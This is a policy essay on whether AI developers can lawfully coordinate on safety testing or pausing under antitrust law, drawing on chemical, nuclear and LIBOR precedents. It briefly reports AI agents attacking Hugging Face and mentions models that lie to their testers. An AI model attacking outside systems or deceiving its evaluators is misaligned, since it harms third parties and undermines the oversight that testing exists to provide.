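In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Four years later the main American trade association for chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to promise to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. In the programme's early years, members assessed their own progress and faced no explicit penalty for falling short.

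In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the promises made a difference. They studied more than 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that companies had to report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and measured each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business, so that they could compare members with firms that had never joined.

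Members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, did not improve their environmental performance faster than other chemical firms, and seem to have improved more slowly. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that some companies used the programme's reputation without doing the work it required, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Because firms chose whether to join, the study cannot completely separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm it attracted. The programme may also have taught non-members better methods, which would hide part of its benefit.

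In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* they estimated that it reduced accidents by about two thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own property and frightens the public about the whole industry, while routine emissions mostly harm people nearby.

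In the 2000s the trade association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems, so a company could no longer just declare that it was following the programme. However, an auditor can certify that a company has a sound system for managing pollution without showing that it pollutes less, and each company still hires its own auditor. King and Lenox's data end too early to show what certification achieved.

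### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. All operators of commercial nuclear plants in the United States belong to it. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies inspects and grades each plant. INPO discusses the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

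These executives have good reason to care about a plant they don't own. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The companies also share the financial risk, since federal law makes the other reactor operators contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

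The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor down, also strengthens INPO's peer pressure. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the closure, INPO told the company's board that its management was at fault, and the top executives left.

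The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its grades of nuclear plants confidential. This helps employees speak openly to inspectors, but it keeps people who live near a plant from learning its grade. A consumer group sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to see INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold those that INPO had given it voluntarily. Because the grades are secret, researchers also cannot check whether plants with good grades have fewer accidents.

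Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer after 1980, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant over the years the damage was growing.

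### Which conditions hold for AI developers

| | NASD, early 1990s | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 5,000 firms, with about 500 market makers | Fewer than 200 companies | A few dozen plant operators at most |
| Who bears the harm | Investors | Mostly neighbours and workers | Neighbours, but also every other operator |
| Sanctions | Fines and expulsion, seldom used against market makers | No explicit penalties | Grades, pressure from peers, dearer insurance |
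| Public supervision | The SEC, which acted after outsiders raised the alarm | None over the programme itself | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| Outside data | Quotes and trades | Reported emissions | Public NRC records, but secret grades |

With three to six members, an AI body would be closer in size to INPO than to the NASD. The members' chief executives could hardly claim not to know which company was careless. Thomas adds that a public agency could watch a dozen developers more closely than FINRA's 3,000 firms. But a small group can also enforce a side agreement more easily, and the body would rely more on each member's fees. If three developers funded it equally, losing one would cut its income by a third, so it would find it hard to discipline a member that could easily leave.

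AI developers share only some of the nuclear companies' exposure to each other's accidents. A catastrophe involving one model could bring restrictions on all developers. But most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could reveal their mistakes to each other without losing customers. An AI developer that admits a failure may lose business to the companies judging it, and its competitors may profit from a small accident.

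This difference could also affect which dangers an AI testing body takes seriously. Its members would have a strong common interest in preventing a catastrophe that discredits the industry, and a much weaker one in preventing fraud or bad advice that harms users one at a time. If the chemical industry is a guide, the body might make real progress on catastrophic risks and very little on harms to individual users. Its success with catastrophic risks would then be poor evidence that it was protecting users from other harms.

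AI developers face little of the outside pressure that supported INPO. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, and no mutual insurer charges developers more for bad grades. SAFA, the planned voluntary standards body, would start without such support, so a member that ignored its rules might face only criticism or expulsion.

Data available to outsiders may be the most important condition that AI safety testing lacks. Christie and Schultz used only price quotes to uncover what the NASD had known and ignored for four years, and King and Lenox relied on emissions data that the law made companies report. Outsiders have no comparable record of how unreleased AI models fail.

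## What competition law forbids and permits

The NASD took no action against its dealers for years, but the Justice Department could still sue them, because antitrust law applies to competitors whether or not a self-regulator oversees them. It also applies to AI developers that test models together or write common standards. The law permits most joint safety work, but it prohibits a few kinds of agreement almost regardless of intent, and an agreement between developers to slow down their work may be one of them.

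### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only when at least two independent parties agree to such a restraint. A developer that decides alone to hold back a model for a year does not violate section 1, even if the delay greatly harms its customers. A developer can also decide on its own to copy a competitor's published safety policy without violating section 1.

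Companies can form an illegal agreement without writing it down or even talking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager for two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they impose a minimum ticket price on cinemas showing their films after the first run, and keep those films out of double bills. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand and that the plan needed all of them to take part. The Supreme Court held that going along with the plan with that knowledge was enough for a conspiracy.

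Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), however, courts have dismissed complaints that allege only that competitors behaved alike. A complaint must also allege facts that suggest an agreement rather than separate decisions. The similar clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies, which let each company respond to a less careful competitor, would probably not be enough on their own to suggest an agreement.

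### Conduct condemned outright and conduct weighed for its effects

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, which means defendants may not argue that the agreement was reasonable or did no harm. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the probability of harm from such agreements "is so high".

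Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The defendants can respond that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Suppose four developers build a hacking test together and agree not to publish results before a common date. The test helps customers compare models. A court would ask whether the developers needed the common date to build the test. If they could have built it with each free to publish at any time, the restriction might be illegal even though the test is lawful.

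The choice between these two approaches will usually decide a case about slowing AI development, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Wording an agreement as joint research does not settle the matter, because members who also privately promise not to release anything until the research is finished have still agreed on release dates.

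The penalties make companies cautious. The government can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a conspiracy cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, their loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the conspirators, which could not make the others contribute. (The figures are invented.)

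### Why a safety motive is not a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price for a project. It argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. The Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgement that competition produces better results, and the Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement by saying that competition between them is too dangerous.

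Safety can still count in a developer's favour if the agreement makes competition work better. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a closer look at a dental association's limits on advertising, because patients struggle to judge dentists' claims and the limits might have protected them from misleading ones. AI developers could use similar reasoning to defend a rule that anyone who advertises a safety score must name the test and the exact model, but they would find it much harder to defend a ban on all safety advertising.

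Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about advanced AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. This may be right, but no court has accepted it, and the engineers could have made a similar argument about people who drive across a badly built bridge.

### Partial protection for research ventures and standards bodies

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects defined conduct from some or all antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures a partial one. Courts must judge the covered work by the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing its written agreement, it is liable only for actual damages. In the example above, that would reduce damages from $360 million to $120 million.

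The act covers joint research and testing, and the exchange of research results. It does not cover exchanging information about prices, sales or marketing unless the research requires it. It also excludes most restrictions on what members may research outside the venture, unless they are needed to protect the venture's secrets. The act could therefore cover developers building a test for biological risks together, but not an agreement among them to stop training larger models.

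Congress extended the act to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The protection covers the body but not the companies whose employees write the standard. In a dispute like *Hydrolevel*, which concerned a boiler code, the engineering society might therefore get some protection, but the manufacturer that misused the code would not.

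SAFA, the planned standards body, may not qualify if open-model developers have as little part in writing its standards as some in the industry expect. It could improve its chances by giving users, researchers and smaller developers real votes.

### Boards run by the people they regulate

A body run by competitors is not exempt from antitrust law just because a government gave it its powers. North Carolina's Board of Dental Examiners was a state agency with eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. When people without dental licences began to offer teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

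The FTC found that North Carolina's dental board had illegally suppressed competition. The board replied that antitrust law does not apply to the acts of a state, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). If active participants in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only when it carries out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be in the same business, and must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions. It must also actually review the substance of those decisions, not just the procedure, because an unused power of review is not enough.

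The three dissenting justices thought that a state agency was part of the state, whoever sat on it, and that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners control a board. An advantage of the majority's rule is that it does not require proof of bad faith, since dentists who profit from the belief that only dentists should whiten teeth may hold it sincerely.

The decision would matter for AI if a state let a board of developers decide who may sell models there. It does not directly cover federal arrangements, where exemptions generally have to come from Congress. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their programme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord is not an act of Congress either, so whatever protection its promise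 of regular meetings offers, customers and states can still sue.

### The rules in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements, concerted practices and decisions by trade associations that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The European Commission relied on the object alone in its 2021 diesel emissions decision. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

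A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is necessary, and leaves real competition in the market. American courts have no equivalent list of conditions, but they ask some of the same questions under the rule of reason.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and companies can use the standard on fair terms. For environmental and other sustainability standards, the guidelines also require that participants stay free to exceed the standard. It is uncertain whether AI safety counts as sustainability, but developers that kept this freedom would avoid the German carmakers' central mistake.

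EU courts have sometimes accepted restrictive rules that serve a legitimate public aim, such as professional ethics. In the 2023 *European Superleague* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A joint promise to delay new models might be such an agreement, so developers would probably have to rely on the four conditions instead.

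### Five acts in order of risk

No court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the ranking below is inferred from cases about other products and from a legal analysis published by Mondaq. According to that analysis, technical warnings are much safer than discussions of release timing, training investment or the pace of innovation.

| What the developers do | Risk under US law | What would increase it |
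|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Low | They add business plans, or agree not to warn affected outsiders |
| Agree on a test method | Fairly low | They choose a test that only their own products can pass, or ban other tests |
| Agree on a threshold | Moderate | Nobody may set a stricter one, or crossing it obliges members to stop |
| Exchange release dates | High | The dates are unpublished and reach people who plan launches |
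| Agree to delay | Highest | They enforce the delay against each other or against outsiders |

Developers have a close precedent for sharing vulnerabilities. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Their statement covered information such as attack signatures and defences, but not prices, output or strategy. The following year Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. That law expired in September 2025 and Congress revived it for a short period, so a company has to check that it is in force. The exemption also may not cover dangers specific to AI, such as a model that lies to its testers.

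A common test method can exclude competitors, as steel conduit makers tried to do in *Allied Tube*. But courts generally judge standards under the rule of reason, and a test that outsiders can run and reproduce is easy to defend.

The risk of a common threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the developers only agree to call a model "high risk" once it completes half the tasks in a hacking test, they share little more than a definition. If every member must then withhold the model from sale, the threshold works as a limit on output. A minimum safeguard, such as a filter that must be added before release, falls in between because the developer can usually still release the model.

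Exchanging release dates may be legal in some circumstances, but it lets each company compete less hard. A developer that learns its main competitor will launch nothing before June can safely postpone its own model until then, even if neither company has promised anything. European law is particularly strict about such exchanges. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice.

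Security teams have to coordinate some dates. If the same jailbreak works on four models, the developers need to know when each fix will be ready, but not when each new model will go on sale.

### Agency guidance and what officials have said

For more than two decades, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines acknowledged that "competitors sometimes need to collaborate" and explained how the agencies would assess joint projects. They also described safety zones, including one for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, but the zones did not protect conduct that is illegal per se.

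The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 without replacing them. The FTC voted three to two for withdrawal, with Andrew Ferguson, later its chairman, voting against. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI laboratories. No replacement is known to have appeared by early December 2026.

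Mondaq collects four statements that current and former officials made soon after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown on 12 September. Ferguson was criticizing regulation combined with an antitrust exemption when he made the "moat-digging" remark. Lina Khan, his predecessor, said that existing laws covered dangerous or defective products and contained no exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the division under Biden, said that real collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

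The agreement among these officials is notable because Khan and Kanter served under a Democratic president and Ferguson and Woodward under a Republican one. But none of them said that developers may slow down together. Woodward's offer also has limited value in court. A company can ask his department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan, but neither the letter nor a favorable meeting stops a state attorney general or a customer from suing.

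| Form of protection | Who grants it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Congress | Removes federal antitrust liability for the conduct it covers |
| Partial safe harbour, as for research ventures | Congress | Lets lawsuits continue but limits damages and rules out automatic condemnation |
| Guidelines or a policy statement | The Justice Department and the FTC | Explain how the agencies will enforce the law, which courts may find persuasive |
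| Business review letter | The Justice Department | States its present intentions towards one described plan |

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of an illegal slowdown deal. They allege a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act and want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

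The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It alleges that the companies made, accepted and confirmed their deal in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs also date some coordination to July, after the leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

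Much of the case depends on remarks about the law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Stan reports, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating, knew the legal risk and went ahead. But Altman may have meant only safety work that is already legal, and a company does not admit to a violation by asking whether it needs permission.

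*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because they can present the essay as a similar open invitation, which each competitor accepted knowing the others had seen it. But the cinema manager in that case demanded specific terms, and the distributors put them into effect. Amodei proposed several steps, and a competitor could agree with him that the industry should slow down and still not promise to do anything. The plaintiffs will probably need evidence that at least two companies committed to something definite.

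They also have to show that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions less valuable, and it is hard to measure how good ChatGPT would have been by now without the agreement. Some of the slowing also has another explanation, since OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it could do that without consulting anyone.

The plaintiffs object to private companies deciding among themselves whether to slow AI development. They accept that it may need to slow, and they do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. That position is also tactically sound, because antitrust law generally protects joint requests to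 the government.

In November a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling was procedural, and no court is known to have decided whether the alleged agreement existed or whether it would be illegal.

### Why a pacing agreement is the hardest case

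A pacing agreement, in which developers agree to slow down or pause, has the strongest safety argument but is also the form of conduct that antitrust law treats most harshly. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It sees little use in pausing alone, because a less careful competitor would take the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, used an open letter to ask every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

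Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how a coordinated pause might work. A developer tests its model for dangerous abilities. If the model fails, the developer stops working on it and the other developers learn of the failure. They then pause work on similar models while researchers study the danger and look for a remedy. All the developers resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

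Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of this plan. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn it outright as a limit on output. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. This version is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.

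The terms that make a pause work also strengthen the legal case against it. Developers will only trust a pause if it includes a clear commitment, a way for them to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff would use the same three terms to prove that an agreement existed and what it required. A vague promise to be careful carries less legal risk, but gives a developer little reason to believe that its competitors will keep it.

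The terms of an agreement to pause may not be enough to show whether it protects the public or the companies' profits. If four developers postpone their next models by six months, they can save on computing power and sell their present models for longer, whatever their motives. The delay harms their customers, while its main benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, goes to everyone. A court that considers only effects on competition would count the harm to customers but might leave out the safety benefit. To include it, the court would have to estimate how much a six-month delay reduces the chance of catastrophe, which experts cannot do with any precision.

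If competitors outside the agreement continue at full speed, the pause costs its members money and may achieve little. The members would then have a reason to put pressure on those competitors, for instance by asking cloud companies not to rent them computing power, which would look more like a boycott than caution.

A company can admit independent evaluators without consulting any competitor, so that part of Amodei's plan doesn't raise this problem. His proposal that developers in democratic countries coordinate their standards and limits does. Holland & Knight explains that these limits could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. All three affect how quickly developers can release better products.

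A law could impose a pause without any agreement between companies, so companies that complied would not be conspiring. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The decision would rest with an official who doesn't sell AI models but would still depend partly on the companies for information.

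### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

Supporters of more legal protection argue that uncertainty alone prevents useful work. A company's lawyers may advise against a joint project that would probably survive in court, because a lawsuit could last for years and be very expensive if they are wrong. Felstead (2025) recounts in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. He wants a narrow, conditional mechanism and opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

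The evidence that uncertainty deters cooperation comes mostly from the companies and people close to them, who have an interest in looser rules. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their agreement to share safety information in March 2025, three months after the old guidelines were withdrawn, so the lack of guidance did not stop them. But people familiar with their later exchanges about model copying said that antitrust worries limited what they shared. Anthropic made its request in 2024, and the old guidelines applied until 11 December of that year, which suggests that restoring them would not be enough.

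Opponents answer that the useful work is already legal and that an exemption would mainly help companies do what the law rightly forbids. *Buist* shows a gap in this argument, since officials can promise not to sue but cannot stop others from suing. But the plaintiffs challenge an alleged agreement to slow down, not the sharing of jailbreaks or the design of tests, so the case does little to show that ordinary safety work is at legal risk.

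In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the answers of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most rejected an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all, because advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, so the answers do not measure opinion across the field, though readers might have expected such a panel to show more support for an exemption.

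Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the companies' request "a ruse". Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, takes a milder view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He thinks existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "exemption" for very different proposals. An exemption for warnings about vulnerabilities would change little, since the legal risk is already low. It would still protect against occasional lawsuits, and companies could hardly use it to form a cartel. An exemption for pacing agreements would permit something that may now be illegal. Its value depends on how likely a catastrophe is, whether a pause would make one less likely, and whether anyone independent could tell a justified pause from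 one that merely benefits the companies.

Earlier in 2026, some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), which links the effort to Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The exemption is not known to have become law by early December. Its wording is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether it would have covered only technical warnings or also a joint slowdown.

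Guidance from the agencies would be quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute. One of the Chamber's experts sees this as an advantage because a statute about AI could soon be out of date. But it is also a weakness for a developer planning a multi-year joint project. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in a single day, and a company that had relied on them was left with only the case law.

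## How hidden agreements are found

A hidden agreement may come to light when a member confesses, an employee talks, or investigators obtain the members' files. Outsiders may also notice an odd pattern in published figures, or repeat a test and get a different result. Each of these has exposed misconduct in other industries, but none is known to have exposed a side agreement in an AI safety body, so their usefulness there is an inference.

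### The race to report

Under US and EU leniency programmes, the first cartel member to report can escape its fine completely, while later ones get a reduction at best.

Suppose two developers have a secret agreement that will earn each of them another $50 million. There is a 10% chance that an authority will discover it and fine each of them $200 million. A developer that is certain of its partner's silence will keep the agreement, since it expects to pay $20 million and gain $50 million. But if the first to report pays nothing, and each has an even chance of being first when both report, the developer does better to report once it thinks there is more than about a 23% chance that its partner will. If the chance of discovery rises to 30%, the expected fine is $60 million, and the developer should report even if it trusts its partner completely. (The figures are invented.)

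It is hard to measure whether leniency works, because researchers only see the cartels that authorities discover. If discoveries fall, there may be fewer cartels or better hidden ones. To address this, Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, reasoned that after a programme is strengthened, discoveries should first rise, as members confess, and then settle below their old level, as fewer firms form cartels. Twenty years of American cases fit this pattern around the programme's expansion in 1993.

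The European evidence is more mixed. Brenner found no such effect for the EU's 1996 programme, but his data ended in 2003, too early to judge an important 2002 revision. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that this revision led more firms to report before an investigation had begun. When the European Commission opened an investigation, reports increased in *other* markets where a member of the same cartel was also colluding, but not in the market under investigation. The two-developer example predicts a rush to report in the investigated market too, so it leaves out something that matters to real firms. For AI, Zhou's result suggests that an investigation of Google or Microsoft in an unrelated market could prompt a firm to report an agreement about safety tests.

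Leniency gives a firm little reason to confess if it does not fear a fine. The US programme covers only criminal violations, such as price fixing and bid rigging. A developer that confessed to agreeing on a safety threshold with its rivals might learn that it had committed no crime, and its customers could still sue it. If five developers have merely noticed that none of them tests its newest model, they have no agreement to confess. Still, firms sometimes confess despite legal uncertainty. Daimler reported the diesel emissions cartel even though the case was the first of its kind.

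### Employees who talk

An employee can report misconduct that the whole management wants to hide. In July 2025 the US Justice Department and the Postal Service began offering rewards for reports of antitrust crimes. The first reward, $1 million, went in January 2026 to a person whose information led to a $3.28 million fine for rigging bids in online used-car auctions. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), an official described a "frenzy" of new reports. That shows interest in the rewards, but not how many of the reports are true.

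The crime must also harm the Postal Service's property or revenue, as Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program* explains. The law firm Sidley, in *Million-Dollar U.S. DOJ Antitrust Reward Underlines Broader and Growing Commitment*, calls this a "broad nexus standard". An agreement among AI developers might qualify if it was criminal and the Postal Service had bought their models.

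Most employees will worry more about losing their jobs than about missing a reward. Several American laws forbid employers from retaliating against whistleblowers, but they cover different people and different kinds of report.

| Law | What a person may report | Does it protect staff of a joint testing body? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act (federal, 2020) | Antitrust crimes, to the federal government or a superior | Yes, including contractors and agents |
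| California's 2025 frontier AI law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of that law | Probably not, because it protects developers' own employees who work on safety risks |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any suspected breach of the law, to a public agency or a superior | Yes, for employees in California |

Suppose an employee of a testing body discovers that its members have secretly agreed to test only older models. It is unclear whether this is an antitrust crime, so the federal law may not protect her. If she works in California and reasonably believes that the agreement breaks antitrust law, the state's general whistleblower law should protect her if she reports it to an agency. A colleague in another state may have much weaker protection. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive covers reports of competition law breaches and extends to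 contractors. None of these laws clearly protects someone who gives the press a side agreement that is harmful but legal.

Internal complaints often fail. Volkswagen admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice, that some of its engineers had objected in 2006 to the software that cheated American emissions tests. The head of engine development decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Engineers raised concerns again when the company improved the software, and a more senior manager approved the change in April 2013. The public did not learn about the cheating until nine years after the first objections.

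### Emails, minutes and deleted files

Documents can show whether firms agreed or only behaved alike, which other evidence leaves open. A federal agency can demand them before it sues anyone. Private plaintiffs usually have to get past a motion to dismiss first, so they need enough public evidence to make an agreement plausible before they can seek private evidence to prove it. The plaintiffs in *Buist* are in this position.

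The people with the most to lose from an investigation also control the files. In August 2015, as Volkswagen's American lawyers prepared an order to preserve documents, an in-house lawyer in Germany made remarks that several employees took as a suggestion to destroy them. Employees at Volkswagen and Audi then destroyed documents, and some asked an outside engineering company to do the same. Ordinary chat settings can also erase evidence. In a case brought by Epic Games, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which disappeared after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting.

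Meeting minutes survive more often than chat messages, but they help investigators only if they record who proposed a change and why. An entry such as "The group agreed to raise the threshold to 50%" could record either an honest technical decision or the result of a side agreement. There are also no minutes when members reach an understanding over dinner.

### What statistics revealed about LIBOR

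A screen is a statistical test that flags patterns that would be unlikely if firms acted independently. Such a pattern in price quotes exposed Nasdaq's dealers. LIBOR is a closer parallel to an AI testing body, because a trade association produced the rate from its members' own reports.

LIBOR was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from each other. For the dollar rate, 16 banks told the British Bankers' Association every day what rate they could borrow at. The association discarded the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaged the middle eight. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result.

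One bank could move the rate even though the calculation discarded the highest and lowest quotes. Suppose sixteen quotes run from 5.30% to 5.45% in steps of 0.01, so that the middle eight average 5.375%. A bank whose honest quote is 5.41% submits 5.29% instead. The calculation discards the false quote, but another bank's 5.33% moves into the middle eight, and the average falls to 5.365%. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that fall is worth $250,000. If the four banks that should have quoted 5.38% to 5.41% all do the same, the average falls four times as far.

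In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* alleged that several banks were reporting borrowing costs much lower than those implied by the price of insurance against their default. *LIBOR Manipulation?*, by Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, recounts this allegation. It also found that one-month dollar LIBOR hardly moved from August 2006 to August 2007, even though comparable interest rates did.

In *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012) looked at the individual quotes. On 8 August 2006, 14 of the 16 banks submitted exactly 5.370%. The next day, 12 submitted exactly 5.330%, a figure no bank had used since June. The banks differed in size and risk, so their costs should have been similar but not identical. If they had gradually learned to copy each other, their quotes would have converged slowly, but they converged abruptly. The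 banks also could not see each other's quotes until after the calculation. Abrantes-Metz and Metz concluded that explicit collusion was the most likely explanation, but insisted that a screen cannot prove it.

Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. On 8 August the Federal Reserve left its target interest rate at 5.25% after 17 consecutive increases, and it kept the rate there for more than a year. That could explain why the banks lowered their quotes together and why LIBOR then stayed almost flat, but it does not easily explain why 12 banks chose the same thousandth of a percentage point.

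Three months after that article appeared, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined Barclays $200 million. According to the CFTC (2012), traders had asked the employees who submitted the bank's quotes to raise or lower them to benefit the traders' contracts. They made these requests regularly from 2005 to 2007 and sometimes later, and the replies included "always happy to help". Barclays traders also worked with traders at other banks to move Euribor, a similar European rate.

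From August 2007 to early 2009, Barclays also submitted low dollar quotes to avoid looking weak. Its honest quotes were higher than other banks', and the press had asked whether it was in trouble. Senior managers told the submitters not to put the bank's "head above the parapet". The submitters objected that the rates were "patently false" but obeyed. In a later case, the CFTC found that the yen submitters at Rabobank and Lloyds TSB had colluded.

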